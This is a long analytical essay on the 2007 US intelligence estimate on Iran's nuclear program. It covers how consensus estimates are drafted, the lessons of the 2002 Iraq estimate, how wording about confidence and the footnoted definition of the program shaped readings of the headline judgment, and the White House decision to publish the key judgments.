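# Publishing consensus estimates: the 2007 Iran intelligence estimate and headline judgments in AI risk reports

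## What a national intelligence estimate is, and why the Iraq estimate of 2002 mattered

On December 3, 2007, the United States government published three pages of *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a secret document of about 140 pages. It was a national intelligence estimate (NIE), the most authoritative written judgment that the US intelligence agencies produce on a question. It opened with the words "We judge with high confidence" and went on to state that Tehran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in the fall of 2003. That clause became the estimate's headline judgment, the sentence that readers and the press repeat as the finding, and it drew attention away from nearly everything else in the three pages.

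The officials who produced the 2007 Iran estimate still defend it. Thomas Fingar chaired the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which drafts and coordinates NIEs. In *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* (2021), he wrote that analysts had reviewed the intelligence several times in twelve years and that the key findings had held. Yet hardly anyone involved liked the estimate's effect. Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013), a case study written for the CIA, quotes President George W. Bush complaining of "a big impact—and not a good one" and his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, calling the affair a "Greek tragedy". Fingar had regrets too. He told Greg Bruno in a 2008 interview, *Fingar: Iran Nuclear Assessment Strong, Framing Of Argument Wasn't*, that his office would have kept the same judgments but framed them differently if it had expected them to be released.

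A sentence in the 2007 Iran estimate did damage even though its authors continued to believe it. To understand how, the reader needs to know what a national intelligence estimate is and what had happened to the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

### How the agencies make an estimate

A national intelligence estimate (NIE) is a consensus estimate, a judgment that a group of agencies or experts issues jointly on an uncertain matter. US intelligence officials have written NIEs since the 1950s. Senior executive branch officials, congressional committee chairs and military commanders can request one, and the National Intelligence Council (NIC) can also start one itself.

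A national intelligence officer, one of the NIC's senior specialists, begins the work with a short paper, called the terms of reference, that sets out the questions, drafting duties and schedule. One or more analysts, often on loan from the CIA, then write a draft. The NIC's own staff criticize it and send it to the other agencies, whose experts comment separately. Agency representatives then meet to go through the text line by line. Officials call this stage coordination, "perhaps with some euphemism", as Treverton puts it, and the meetings can become heated.

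The representatives also decide how much confidence to attach to each main judgment. Those who cannot persuade their colleagues may write a dissent, traditionally in a footnote. The text then goes for final approval to the National Intelligence Board, made up of the heads of the agencies and led by the director of national intelligence. The approved estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of Congress. The NIC's vice chairman told Senate investigators that the process typically takes three to six months.

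Insiders disagree about how much the procedure is worth. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 briefing for members of Congress, cites a former deputy director of central intelligence, John McLaughlin, who thought that negotiation watered the judgments down. It also quotes a 2004 internal review that found NIEs seldom contained new analysis, since the drafters were usually compiling their own earlier papers. Other officials valued the process because it forced disagreements into the open. Both views can be right, because an estimate that shows what the agencies agree on and where they disagree is useful to a president even when none of the facts are new.

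Every NIE opens with its key judgments, a summary of its conclusions a few pages long. They are an extreme case of the "bottom line up front" style that CIA instructors teach new analysts. A State Department analyst told the Senate investigators that many readers get no further. For a time in the 1990s, the NIC called this part the "president's summary" and had the vice chairman and a few analysts write it without line-by-line negotiation, so that it would better suit busy officials. By 2007 the agencies were again negotiating the summary among themselves. Fingar complained to Bruno about the critics of the Iran estimate, saying "you can't fit the whole book on the book jacket". But the agencies had written these key judgments for officials who already knew the subject, unlike the readers of a book jacket.

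### Likelihood and confidence

The published pages of the Iran estimate included a box explaining the agencies' vocabulary. It separates two things that ordinary speech often confuses. The first is likelihood, which is how probable the agencies think an event or state of affairs is. The box ranks likelihood on a seven-step scale, from "remote" through "even chance" to "almost certainly", without giving percentages. "Probably" and "likely" mean better than even. "Might" and "may" mean that the agencies could not estimate the likelihood, usually because they lacked information. The agencies use "we cannot rule out" for something improbable whose consequences would be serious enough to mention.

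Confidence levels describe the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. High confidence means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid answer, but according to the box, such a judgment is still "not a fact or a certainty". Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is doubtful or fragmentary, or that the agencies have serious worries about the sources.

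Two judgments can have the same likelihood but different levels of confidence, depending on how far new information could change the estimate. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin puts the chance of heads at one half with high confidence, because there is nothing more to find out about the coin. Asked whether an unfamiliar restaurant across town opens on Mondays, the same person might also say one half, but with low confidence, because one phone call would settle the matter.

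The Iran estimate sometimes used both scales in one sentence. It assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material, which meant that the import was more likely than not but the evidence for it was poor. The estimate's famous first clause has a confidence level but no likelihood word, so a reader who skipped the box could easily take "high confidence" for a probability close to one.

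### The two halves of a bomb program

To build a nuclear weapon, a country needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a device that will make it explode. Iran's main route to the material was enrichment, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas at high speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, research reactors can use 20 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. Centrifuges can produce uranium at all of these levels. A government that enriches uranium openly for power stations therefore also acquires equipment and experience it would need for a bomb, whatever it intends.

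Weaponization means designing and building the explosive device itself. In the implosion type that Iran had worked on, a shell of conventional explosive squeezes the nuclear core quickly and evenly enough to start a chain reaction. Engineers have to cast and machine the uranium metal for the core and build a precise detonation system.

For most countries, fissile material is the harder part. The Office of Technology Assessment (1993), then a research arm of Congress, called obtaining it "the greatest single obstacle" to a bomb. Fingar's lecture *Reducing Uncertainty* (2009) calls it the "pacing element", because a country can't have a weapon until it has enough material, however far its engineers have got with the device. In 2007 the agencies thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. Their discovery that weaponization work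 had stopped did not change those dates, because Iran's declared enrichment was continuing. A footnote to the first clause gave a scope definition, which states what a term covers and leaves out. It excluded the declared enrichment from "nuclear weapons program".

Once a country has a large stock of partly enriched uranium, building the device can take longer than producing the material for it. The Congressional Research Service reports that by March 2022 US officials put the time Iran would need to produce material for one weapon at as little as a week, while a State Department official estimated about a year for weaponization. In 2007 Iran was nowhere near having such a stock, so for anyone worried about an Iranian bomb, the centrifuges mattered more than the halt in weapons work.

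### Iraq, October 2002

In September 2002, with Congress about to debate a war against Iraq, four members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for an NIE on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The agencies had never written one devoted to the subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes what followed. The NIC had its instructions by September 12. Its officers worked largely from language in older papers and circulated a draft on September 23. They held a single all-day coordination meeting on September 25 and sent out a second draft the next day. The agency heads approved the text on October 1. Nobody sent it to outside experts, and the NIC's vice chairman later said they would have been only "an amen chorus".

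In the estimate's key judgments, the agencies said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most agencies said it was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, US investigators found no active chemical, biological or nuclear weapons program. A presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in nearly everything they judged about Iraq's weapons before the war. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the major key judgments overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it.

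They blamed groupthink above all. Analysts expected to find weapons, so they read ambiguous evidence as proof and explained missing evidence as Iraqi concealment. They also based some conclusions on earlier judgments without accounting for the doubts about those judgments. For example, the estimate that Iraq held up to 500 metric tons of chemical agent depended largely on a judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment depended largely on the presence of a specific tanker truck, which analysts took as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration. Fingar adds that agencies tend to overstate threats to get busy officials' attention and to avoid being accused later of failing to warn.

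The estimate was secret, but the CIA released a 28-page white paper to the public on October 4, 2002. White House deputies had asked for an unclassified paper in May, months before the senators asked for an NIE. The draft still lacked a proper summary when the NIE was finished, so the NIC's staff edited the NIE's secret key judgments and put them at the front of the white paper. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two versions.

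| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons stock | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, after an admission that "we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons", with no such admission |
| Imported aluminum tubes | Most agencies link them to a revived nuclear program; the Department of Energy thinks they "probably are not part of the program" | Most specialists think Iraq wants them for enrichment; "some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
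| Small unmanned aircraft | Probably for delivering biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees in a footnote | Most analysts believe they are probably for delivering biological agents; no footnote |

The chemical weapons entry shows why the distinction between likelihood and confidence matters. The white paper kept the word "probably" but left out the admission about the evidence, so readers learned how likely the agencies thought the stockpile was but could not tell how little the agencies knew about it.

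Readers did not learn who dissented on the tubes, or that anyone dissented on the aircraft. In both cases the unnamed agency was the one best placed to know, since the Department of Energy employed the government's leading nuclear experts and the Air Force had the main responsibility for technical analysis of unmanned aircraft. Even the secret version, which said "most agencies", made the majority on the tubes look stronger than it was. Of the four agencies that analyzed evidence from all sources, two thought the tubes were for a nuclear program and two thought they probably were not. Two agencies whose job was to collect intelligence made up the rest of the majority.

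The officer in charge of the white paper told the committee that he had removed phrases such as "we judge" for style, because he did not know whose name the paper would carry and so who "we" would be. The committee replied that a 1998 white paper had expressed doubt almost entirely without using "we". NIC officials said that they did not air disagreements between agencies in public documents. If Iraq learned that some American experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. This is a serious argument for secrecy, but the omissions made the agencies look more united and more certain to the public than they were. Someone also added a phrase to the white paper raising the possibility of biological attacks on the US homeland, whereas the secret text had foreseen such attacks only if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge.

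The agencies were wrong about Iraq, and the white paper made them sound surer than they were. Keeping the hedges would not have corrected their conclusions. The secret key judgments also said flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", and CIA analysts later told the committee that they would have preferred to begin that statement with "we judge" or "we assess". Several analysts thought that more time would have improved the wording but left the conclusions the same.

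The differences between the secret estimate and the public white paper also caused political damage. Senators who had read the secret estimate protested as soon as the white paper came out. Within days George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, declassified more material, including the view that Iraq was unlikely to attack the United States with chemical or biological weapons unless provoked. *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) quotes Pat Roberts, the intelligence committee's Republican chairman, as doubting that Congress would have voted for war had it known what his committee later learned. The National Security Archive (2004) lists two further releases of the secret estimate, a White House extract in July 2003 and a CIA version in June 2004, which let anyone compare it with the white paper.

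### The reforms

When Fingar took over the NIC in mid-2005, his two highest priorities were to improve NIEs and to restore trust in them. The main changes were in place by January 2007, when the agencies published the key judgments of a new estimate on Iraq with a description of the procedure. Five senior officials, including the heads of the CIA's clandestine service and the National Security Agency, now had to submit formal assessments of the strengths, weaknesses and credibility of the sources behind the critical judgments. The clandestine service also checked drafts for sources that had been seriously questioned or that the originating agency had withdrawn. Every NIE was to include the box on likelihood and confidence.

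Dissents moved from the footnotes to the key judgments, where agencies had to display their differences prominently and explain the reasons for them. The summary of the Iran estimate therefore showed that the State Department's analysts thought Iran was unlikely to be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium before 2013, and explained why. The range that the agencies jointly gave began in 2010.

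Because of the white paper, the NIC also decided not to write a separate public version again. The estimate and its key judgments, Treverton writes, "would stand on their own". This eliminated the chance to cut hedges before publication, but also the stage when someone might have rewritten the summary for readers who did not know the subject. After 2002, any official who tried to do that late in the process would have seemed to be manipulating the estimate.

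Most of these reforms addressed the faults of the 2002 estimate, which were weak evidence and too little candor about doubt. A directive on analytic standards, in force from June 2007, also required analysts to point out changes from their earlier assessments. According to Treverton, the agencies opened the Iran estimate with the halt in Iran's nuclear weapons program because, under these new rules, they had to highlight what had changed.

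## How the 2007 estimate was written and what it says

In May 2005 the US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, a year and a half before the earlier assessment. As late as June 2007 they had an almost finished estimate that repeated the 2005 view, and they were planning to deliver it that summer when new intelligence arrived.

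### The draft of June 2007

Both assessments stem from events in 2002 and 2003, which Treverton summarizes. In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed two undisclosed nuclear sites, a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, then reported that Iran had not declared nuclear material and facilities as required. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It signed the protocol in December, followed it for about two years, and then stopped. Iran resumed enrichment in January 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that December.

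In late 2006 the NIC decided to write a new estimate. Some of the information behind the 2005 assessment was several years old, and Iran's progress with enrichment had led officials to ask how soon it could have a bomb. Fingar also thought his reforms had made the council ready for the scrutiny an estimate on Iran would attract.

Congress also wanted an estimate, because some members feared that the administration was preparing for war with Iran. In late September 2006 both houses passed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2007, which required a comprehensive NIE on Iran in section 1213. The Senate Democrats' press release *Congress Passes New Measures to Hold Administration Accountable* (2006) presented the provision as a way to watch the administration's Iran policy more closely. Iran Nuclear Watch's blog post *New National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Underway* (2006) reported that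 the deadline was 90 days after the act became law and that the agencies had already started work on an Iran estimate.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the act called for a secret document and an unclassified summary of its key judgments, as far as protecting intelligence sources and methods allowed. The agencies nevertheless wrote the key judgments for officials with security clearances.

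The NIC made the task more manageable by agreeing to write three estimates on Iran instead of one comprehensive estimate. *Remarks and Q&A by the Deputy Director of National Intelligence For Analysis* (Fingar, 2008) is a talk Fingar gave in San Francisco two months after the estimate came out. He said that, to his knowledge, Congress had never before written such a requirement into law. He objected to legislators dictating the questions because he thought it came too close to dictating the answers.

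The nuclear estimate reached Fingar in early June 2007, needing only approval by the National Intelligence Board. He took it for the final draft and thought it was "a pretty good estimate", with more detail than earlier ones and answers to some new questions, but "basically it hadn't changed anything". The journalist Gareth Porter also reports that the first draft described Iran as still running a nuclear weapons program. He argues that the agencies never had hard evidence for the program they described in 2001 and 2005.

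### New intelligence and the fear of deception

A long effort to collect more intelligence on Iran had begun to produce results in the first half of 2007. Fingar partly credited a change in how analysts ask for information. They used to request everything. Under the new rules, each analyst could make about three requests, and had to say which question each request would answer and where collectors might find the material. He said the intelligence that came in on Iran was voluminous and from several sources, with hundreds of names and a great deal of technical detail.

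At first nobody knew whether the new material was reliable. The drafters stopped the approval process and started over, checking the new material and their existing beliefs against each other. A couple of months later, they realized that they might have to reverse an important judgment, and they warned a few officials in the administration and Congress that this was possible but not yet decided. Fingar and Vann Van Diepen, the national intelligence officer for weapons of mass destruction, also had to explain the delay to members of Congress, who were unhappy about it.

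Some outsiders suspected another reason for the delay. That November, the left-leaning news site Common Dreams (2007) carried an article reporting signs that the White House had ordered the drafters to reconsider how many years Iran would need. Fingar said "categorically" that nobody in the administration had applied pressure or interfered. He was defending his own office, so his word alone does not settle the matter. But the published dates for enrichment barely differ from those of 2005, so any White House pressure to change them had little effect.

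The drafters' greatest worry was that Iran had planted the information. A government trying to avoid sanctions or an attack would have good reason to convince its enemies that it had given up on weapons. According to Treverton, the drafters repeatedly checked the material for signs of deception. Specialists from the Energy Department's weapons laboratories examined the technical details. The drafters also considered almost a dozen explanations for the information and put the alternatives in an annex to the estimate. Fingar considered the failure to weigh such alternatives the worst flaw of the Iraq estimate.

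Other people then tested the argument. Fingar had a separate analytic standards staff review the draft, and brought in the ombudsman who handles complaints of political interference. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told Treverton that he had kept two of the authors in his office for several afternoons, "playing stump the dummy", and challenged them to prove their case. He thought they had. Agency representatives held several rounds of coordination, each lasting days, whereas the Iraq estimate had gone through only one such meeting, which took a single day.

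These checks make it harder to dismiss the estimate as careless, but outsiders can't judge how well the drafters tested for deception without seeing the intelligence and the annex. The full estimate was still secret when Fingar published *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* in 2021.

More than a hundred people worked on the estimate. It included reporting up to October 31, 2007, and ran to 140 pages with almost 1,500 source notes. (Fingar said about 100 pages in his 2009 lecture, but 140 in both 2008 and 2021.) The key judgments filled about two and a half pages.

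### Why the halt came first

The National Intelligence Board met on November 27 and first decided to publish neither the estimate nor the key judgments. Its members therefore reviewed the text as a secret document for senior officials who knew the subject well. Within days, President Bush overruled the decision not to publish.

The board thought most of the draft confirmed earlier estimates. The main exception was the halt, which Treverton reports the members thought important enough to lead with. They wanted the judgment that Iran was keeping its options open to come right after it. This order made sense for readers who remembered the 2005 assessment, because the halt was the new finding.

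The agencies' new rules also favored it. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, took effect on June 21, 2007, a few weeks after the June draft reached Fingar. The version that replaced it, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to state how their major judgments on a topic agree with or differ from those the agencies have published before, and to make clear what new information or reasoning led to their judgments. Officials base policies on intelligence judgments, so they need to know when one they relied on no longer holds.

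The 2015 text of the directive does not require analysts to put a change of view first. They could satisfy it with a plain statement further down, or with a comparison table like the one the NIC put at the end of the Iran key judgments. Unless the 2007 wording was much stricter, the agencies had to point out that their view had changed, but the board chose to open with it.

When an interviewer for the Council on Foreign Relations mentioned that some people called the estimate an "about-face", Fingar accepted the term. He said it was a different judgment based on new information that other evidence had corroborated.

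### The first key judgment, clause by clause

The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), as published, contains eight key judgments, lettered A to H. In the opening sentence of Judgment A, the longest, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was "at a minimum" leaving itself the possibility of building such weapons later. The words "at a minimum" allow that Iran may have been doing more than keeping that option open.

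In the next sentence, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had acted mainly in response to growing international scrutiny and pressure after its secret nuclear work was exposed. This judgment covered both the halt and Iran's public steps that fall, when it suspended declared enrichment and promised to sign the Additional Protocol. Further down, the agencies expressed the same judgment more cautiously, writing that Iran "probably" halted the program because of pressure. The two versions are compatible, since analysts can have good evidence that something is more likely than not. But a reader who saw only the first would think the agencies were surer of the explanation than they were.

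Five bullet points follow, and the first four move from the past to the present. In the first, the agencies wrote, again with high confidence, that Iranian military bodies had been working on nuclear weapons under government direction until the fall of 2003. Iran had always denied this. Fingar counted it among the estimate's main findings, because the agencies were now much surer than before of the secret program's existence and size. The finding that Iran had halted the program also depends on it.

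The agencies also had high confidence that the halt had lasted "at least several years". The Department of Energy and the NIC added in parentheses that, because of gaps in the intelligence, they had only moderate confidence that stopping "those activities" amounted to stopping the entire weapons program. They did not doubt that the known work had ended, but they were less sure that the agencies knew about all of it.

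This reservation applies to the estimate's first clause, which states without qualification that Tehran halted "its nuclear weapons program." Two participants, including the body that drafted the document, did not have high confidence in that statement if "program" meant the whole program. The agencies disclosed the disagreement in the key judgments, as the reforms after Iraq required, but not until the second bullet point.

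The agencies were less confident about what Iran was doing in 2007 than about what it had done in 2003. They had moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted its program by mid-2007, but they added that "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons". They had moderate-to-high confidence that Iran did not yet have a nuclear weapon. Officials deciding what to do about Iran mostly needed to know about the present and the future.

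*Understanding the NIE* (Squassoni, 2007), written ten days after the estimate was published, observed that many readers had gone straight from the halt to the conclusion that Iran no longer intended to build weapons. Squassoni, a nonproliferation specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out that intelligence agencies learn about capabilities much more easily than about intentions, because very few people know the real plans in a secret weapons program.

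An example with invented numbers shows how far the first sentence is from a statement about the present. Suppose the probability that Iran halted its program in 2003 was 0.9. Suppose also that, if it did halt, the probability that it had not restarted by mid-2007 was 0.7. The probability that Iran had no program in mid-2007 is then

0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

The remaining 0.37 combines 0.10 for a program that never stopped and 0.27 for one that stopped and restarted. Someone could therefore be 90 percent sure of the halt and still think there was a 37 percent chance that Iran was working on a weapon in 2007.

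The agencies gave no such numbers, and a reader can't work them out from the confidence levels, because a confidence level is not a probability. "Moderate confidence" could mean that the analysts thought a restart very unlikely or only somewhat unlikely. The example shows only that "Iran has no weapons program" requires both a halt and no restart, so it can't be more probable than either.

### What counted as the "nuclear weapons program"

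The agencies defined the scope of the word "program" in a footnote to the first clause. The definition applies throughout the estimate and divides Iran's nuclear work as follows.

| Kind of work | Part of the "nuclear weapons program"? |
|---|---|
| Designing a nuclear weapon | Yes |
| Weaponization | Yes |
| Covert uranium conversion | Yes |
| Covert uranium enrichment | Yes |
| Declared civil uranium conversion | No |
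| Declared civil uranium enrichment, as at Natanz | No |

Conversion is the chemical step before enrichment, in which a plant turns processed uranium ore into the gas that centrifuges spin. The footnote counts secret conversion and enrichment as part of the "nuclear weapons program" but excludes work that Iran had declared and described as civil, even though the equipment and the physics can be identical. Natanz was an undisclosed site until the dissidents exposed it in 2002, but by 2007 it was Iran's main declared enrichment plant, so the definition excluded it.

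If the first clause had included the footnote, it would have read roughly that in the fall of 2003 Iran stopped designing and building a nuclear device and stopped its secret work on uranium, and that its declared enrichment was a separate matter. Iran had also suspended declared enrichment that fall, which made the two halts easy to confuse. By the time the estimate appeared, Iran had been enriching openly again for almost two years, but according to the agencies it had probably not resumed work on a device or its secret uranium work.

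The definition also covers some work about which the agencies were less certain. In judgment F they wrote that growing intelligence pointed to past covert conversion and enrichment. They judged that Iran "probably" halted this work in 2003 and "probably" had not restarted it by mid-2007. The estimate's first clause has no "probably", although the footnote counts this covert work as part of the program that Iran halted. The agencies evidently had better evidence about the design work than about covert enrichment, but they put both under one phrase and one confidence level.

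The agencies had a reason to treat declared enrichment separately. They assessed with moderate confidence that if Iran made highly enriched uranium for a weapon, it would probably use covert facilities rather than the declared sites that inspectors visited. They also stated in the scope note, a page of explanation before the key judgments, that they had not assumed Iran intended to acquire nuclear weapons and would take "full account" of activities that were at least partly civil. Counting every centrifuge as weapons work would have assumed that intent from the start, which the agencies had reason to avoid after Iraq. Critics soon questioned whether such an important exclusion belonged in a footnote.

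The agencies also left plutonium and missiles out of the footnote, though they dealt with plutonium in judgment G. Fingar divided Iran's effort into fissile material, missiles and weaponization, and said that in 2007 Iran was pressing ahead with the first two and had stopped only weaponization.

### When Iran could have the material

Judgments B and C deal with fissile material. The agencies thought Iran had probably not imported enough for a bomb, although they couldn't rule out that it had bought some, or even a finished weapon, or would do so later. Without such a purchase, Iran would have to make its own material, and the agencies had high confidence that it had not yet made enough.

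Centrifuges were probably the quickest way to do it. Iran had installed many of them at Natanz in 2007, but the agencies judged with moderate confidence that it still had significant technical problems running them. They then gave three dates for when Iran would be technically capable of producing enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon:

- Late 2009 was the earliest possible date, but they thought it "very unlikely".
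- Some time between 2010 and 2015 was probable.
- The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran was unlikely to manage it before 2013, because of technical problems and problems in running the program.

The agencies held the first two judgments with moderate confidence, and all of them accepted that Iran might not succeed until after 2015.

These sentences are somewhat hard to read because they combine the agencies' two scales. The late-2009 judgment contains a date, a likelihood ("very unlikely") and a confidence level ("moderate"). A hurried reader could remember only "2009", or could take "moderate confidence" to mean that 2009 was moderately likely. Since 2015, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has forbidden analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It also assigns percentages to the likelihood words,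 so "very unlikely" now means 5 to 20 percent.

The dates are for producing the material for a bomb, not a finished bomb. Fingar said in his lecture that the secret text also covered how long Iran would need to turn the uranium into a weapon. The published part leaves this out, but Squassoni wrote that specialists generally assumed about six months. If they were right, and work on a device could resume without much delay, the halt in weaponization would have added little to the time Iran needed.

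The agencies were more definite about plutonium, the other route to a bomb. They had high confidence that Iran could not make and separate enough for a weapon before about 2015.

### Whether Iran would start again

In the remaining judgments the agencies tried to look ahead. They had high confidence that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to build nuclear weapons eventually, if it decided to. Its engineers were meanwhile developing skills that would help, for example in civilian enrichment. The agencies also had high confidence that since 2003 Iran had been running commercial and conventional military research projects, some of which would be of limited use for a nuclear weapon.

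The agencies could not tell whether Iran would maintain the halt while it considered its options or might already have set a deadline or condition for restarting. They reasoned that if Iran had stopped because of pressure, its leaders were weighing benefits and drawbacks, not rushing toward a weapon regardless of the consequences. Some mixture of threats and opportunities might therefore persuade them to extend the halt, though the agencies admitted it was "difficult to specify" what that mixture might be.

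The agencies also judged, with moderate confidence, that convincing Iran's leaders to forgo nuclear weapons would be difficult. Many of the leaders probably saw a link between nuclear weapons and the country's security, and Iran had spent considerable effort on weapons from at least the late 1980s to 2003. The agencies thought that only a political decision by Iran's leaders could plausibly keep the country from eventually building a bomb, and that the leaders could always reverse that decision.

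This was the part that Fingar most wanted policymakers to notice. His intended message was that they did not have a lot of time but seemed to have a way of dealing with Iran short of force. That argument depends on the claim that pressure caused the halt, which later events did not obviously support. Squassoni pointed out that Iran had since gone back on both of its public concessions, and asked what that implied about its vulnerability to pressure. The agencies recorded the return to enrichment in judgment C, but in the published pages they did not mention that Iran had abandoned the Additional Protocol or discuss what either reversal meant for their argument.

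### The comparison with 2005

The last page of the release is a table comparing the National Intelligence Council's new judgments with those of May 2005. A summary follows.

| Question | May 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Is Iran trying to build nuclear weapons? | It is determined to, despite pressure (high confidence), though not "immovable" | It halted its program in 2003 (high confidence) and had not restarted by mid-2007 (moderate). Its present intentions are unknown, but it is at least keeping the option open (moderate-to-high) |
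| When is success likely? | A weapon is unlikely before the early to middle 2010s (moderate confidence) | Enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon probably between 2010 and 2015 (moderate confidence); State Department bureau: unlikely before 2013 |
| What is the earliest possible date? | Enough fissile material by the end of the decade, if Iran progresses faster than it has so far | Enough highly enriched uranium by late 2009, but this is very unlikely (moderate confidence) |

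Only the first row shows a real reversal. In 2005 the agencies described Iran's government as determined to get nuclear weapons, but in 2007 they said it had stopped working on them before the 2005 assessment was written, and that they did not know its aims.

Even on this point, the 2005 and 2007 judgments differ less than they seem to. The agencies wrote in 2005 that Iran was not "immovable", so they already allowed that its leaders might respond to pressure. In 2007 they still thought that Iran was at least keeping open the option of a weapon. Fingar overstated the change when he told his Stanford audience that before 2007 the agencies had seen no chance of deterring Iran and thought only force could stop it.

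The other two rows hardly differ. The agencies gave a likely date for a weapon in 2005 and for the uranium in 2007, but both times they expected Iran to need until some time in the first half of the 2010s.

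## Publication in December 2007 and its effect on policy

On October 24, 2007, Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, wrote to his workforce that the key judgments of NIEs "should not be declassified". Less than six weeks later, his office published the key judgments on Iran, after President Bush had overruled the agencies over the preceding weekend.

### Six days from secrecy to release

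McConnell's policy also covered how analysts should write. Aftergood (2007), in *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates*, quoted his instruction that nobody drafting an estimate should have a "predisposition to declassify" it. The analysts drafting the Iran key judgments that autumn therefore had instructions not to write for the public. McConnell feared that analysts who expected publication would become less bold or describe events differently. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who advised the CIA on declassification, agreed. He thought anyone writing a summary for release would find it hard not to wonder how a sentence would read in the *New York Times*. Michael Tanji, who had worked on several estimates, replied that public opinion was never a consideration.

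The board of agency heads followed the policy on Tuesday, November 27, and chose to keep the key judgments secret. Intelligence officials briefed Bush the next day. Treverton writes that Congress received the estimate on Saturday, December 1, but Hadley told reporters that the committees had received it on Monday morning. If the earlier date is right, members of Congress may have had the text while Bush was still deciding, and the judgments would already have been harder to keep secret. McConnell's office released them on Monday, December 3.

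According to Fingar, whom Treverton quotes, a few people in the administration and Congress learned weeks in advance that the judgment on weaponization might change, and all of them heard the same thing. In the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Stephen Hadley* (2007), Hadley said he, Vice President Dick Cheney and other senior officials had met the week before the board did, to question the preliminary findings.

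Bush was vaguer, saying in the White House transcript *Press Conference by the President* (2007) that McConnell had come to him in August with new information but "didn't tell me what the information was". That is consistent with Fingar's account only if the warnings came later or went to other people.

### The reasons for publishing

Bush publicly explained the release on December 4, saying that people ought to know the facts as his administration saw them. Its members had spoken plainly about Iran's weapons program earlier that year, he said, so Americans should know that the government had reevaluated it. Fingar told Treverton's readers that releasing the estimate was "the right thing to do". The argument was that the United States had for years used its intelligence to persuade other governments to act against Iran, and owed them a correction. The agencies had not wanted the release,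 but Fingar wrote in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that he found this argument hard to disagree with.

Bush gave another reason in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010). He expected such a striking conclusion to leak, and he wanted to "shape the news stories with the facts". Cheney told Politico on December 5, 2007 that everyone involved had expected a leak, and added, "Everything leaks." McConnell had rejected this reasoning in October. Under his guidance, a possible leak was not sufficient grounds for declassifying key judgments, according to Government Executive's *Keeping Secrets* (2008).

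Hadley stressed that the 2005 judgment was on the public record, so even without a leak, members of Congress would compare the new estimate with it and accuse the administration of withholding information. In any case, Congress had asked for an unclassified summary when it ordered the estimate, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out the day after the release.

All of these reasons favored publishing the key judgments, and the participants' accounts don't show which mattered most. Even Cheney, who favored military action against Iran more than anyone else in the administration, thought the judgments had to be published.

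For some time the public did not know who had decided to publish the estimate. Donald Kerr, McConnell's deputy, wrote in *Statement by the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence* (2007) that officials had discussed the release with "senior policy makers" and that the agencies took responsibility for choosing which portions to declassify. Readers could easily conclude that the agencies had wanted to publish. Fingar complained in 2009 that the White House had ordered the release but "declined to take responsibility" for it. His complaint is slightly unfair to Bush, who began to tell reporters on December 4 that the text was public "because I wanted", then broke off and spoke of what his administration believed.

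Few people seem to have noticed that the White House made the decision to publish. When Fingar said so two years later, the arms control analyst Joshua Pollack wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009), "This comes as news." By then critics had long suspected the agencies of publishing the estimate to limit the president's options. The board's vote for secrecy is strong evidence against that suspicion.

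### Why Hadley left the text alone

Hadley described the problem to Treverton in 2012. McConnell brought him the estimate and said it could not be made public, but Hadley's side answered that it had to be, because of the 2005 judgment. McConnell took the document away and returned it with only trivial edits, "the proverbial 'happy changed to glad'", since the board had already approved the wording. "I'm caught," Hadley recalled. Congress would have the secret version and could compare the two line by line, so any change of substance he made would bring back the charge of manipulation that had followed the 2002 white paper on Iraq. He thought the key judgments would have been written very differently if they had been meant for the public from the start.

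His argument explains why he couldn't rewrite the first sentence or move the footnote into it, but not why officials published so little alongside the text. Kerr could word his statement as he liked, and it filled about a page, but he did not mention enrichment. He also wrote that "our understanding of Iran's capabilities has changed", although the dates for enriched uranium had hardly moved and the real reversal concerned Iran's weapons work and intentions.

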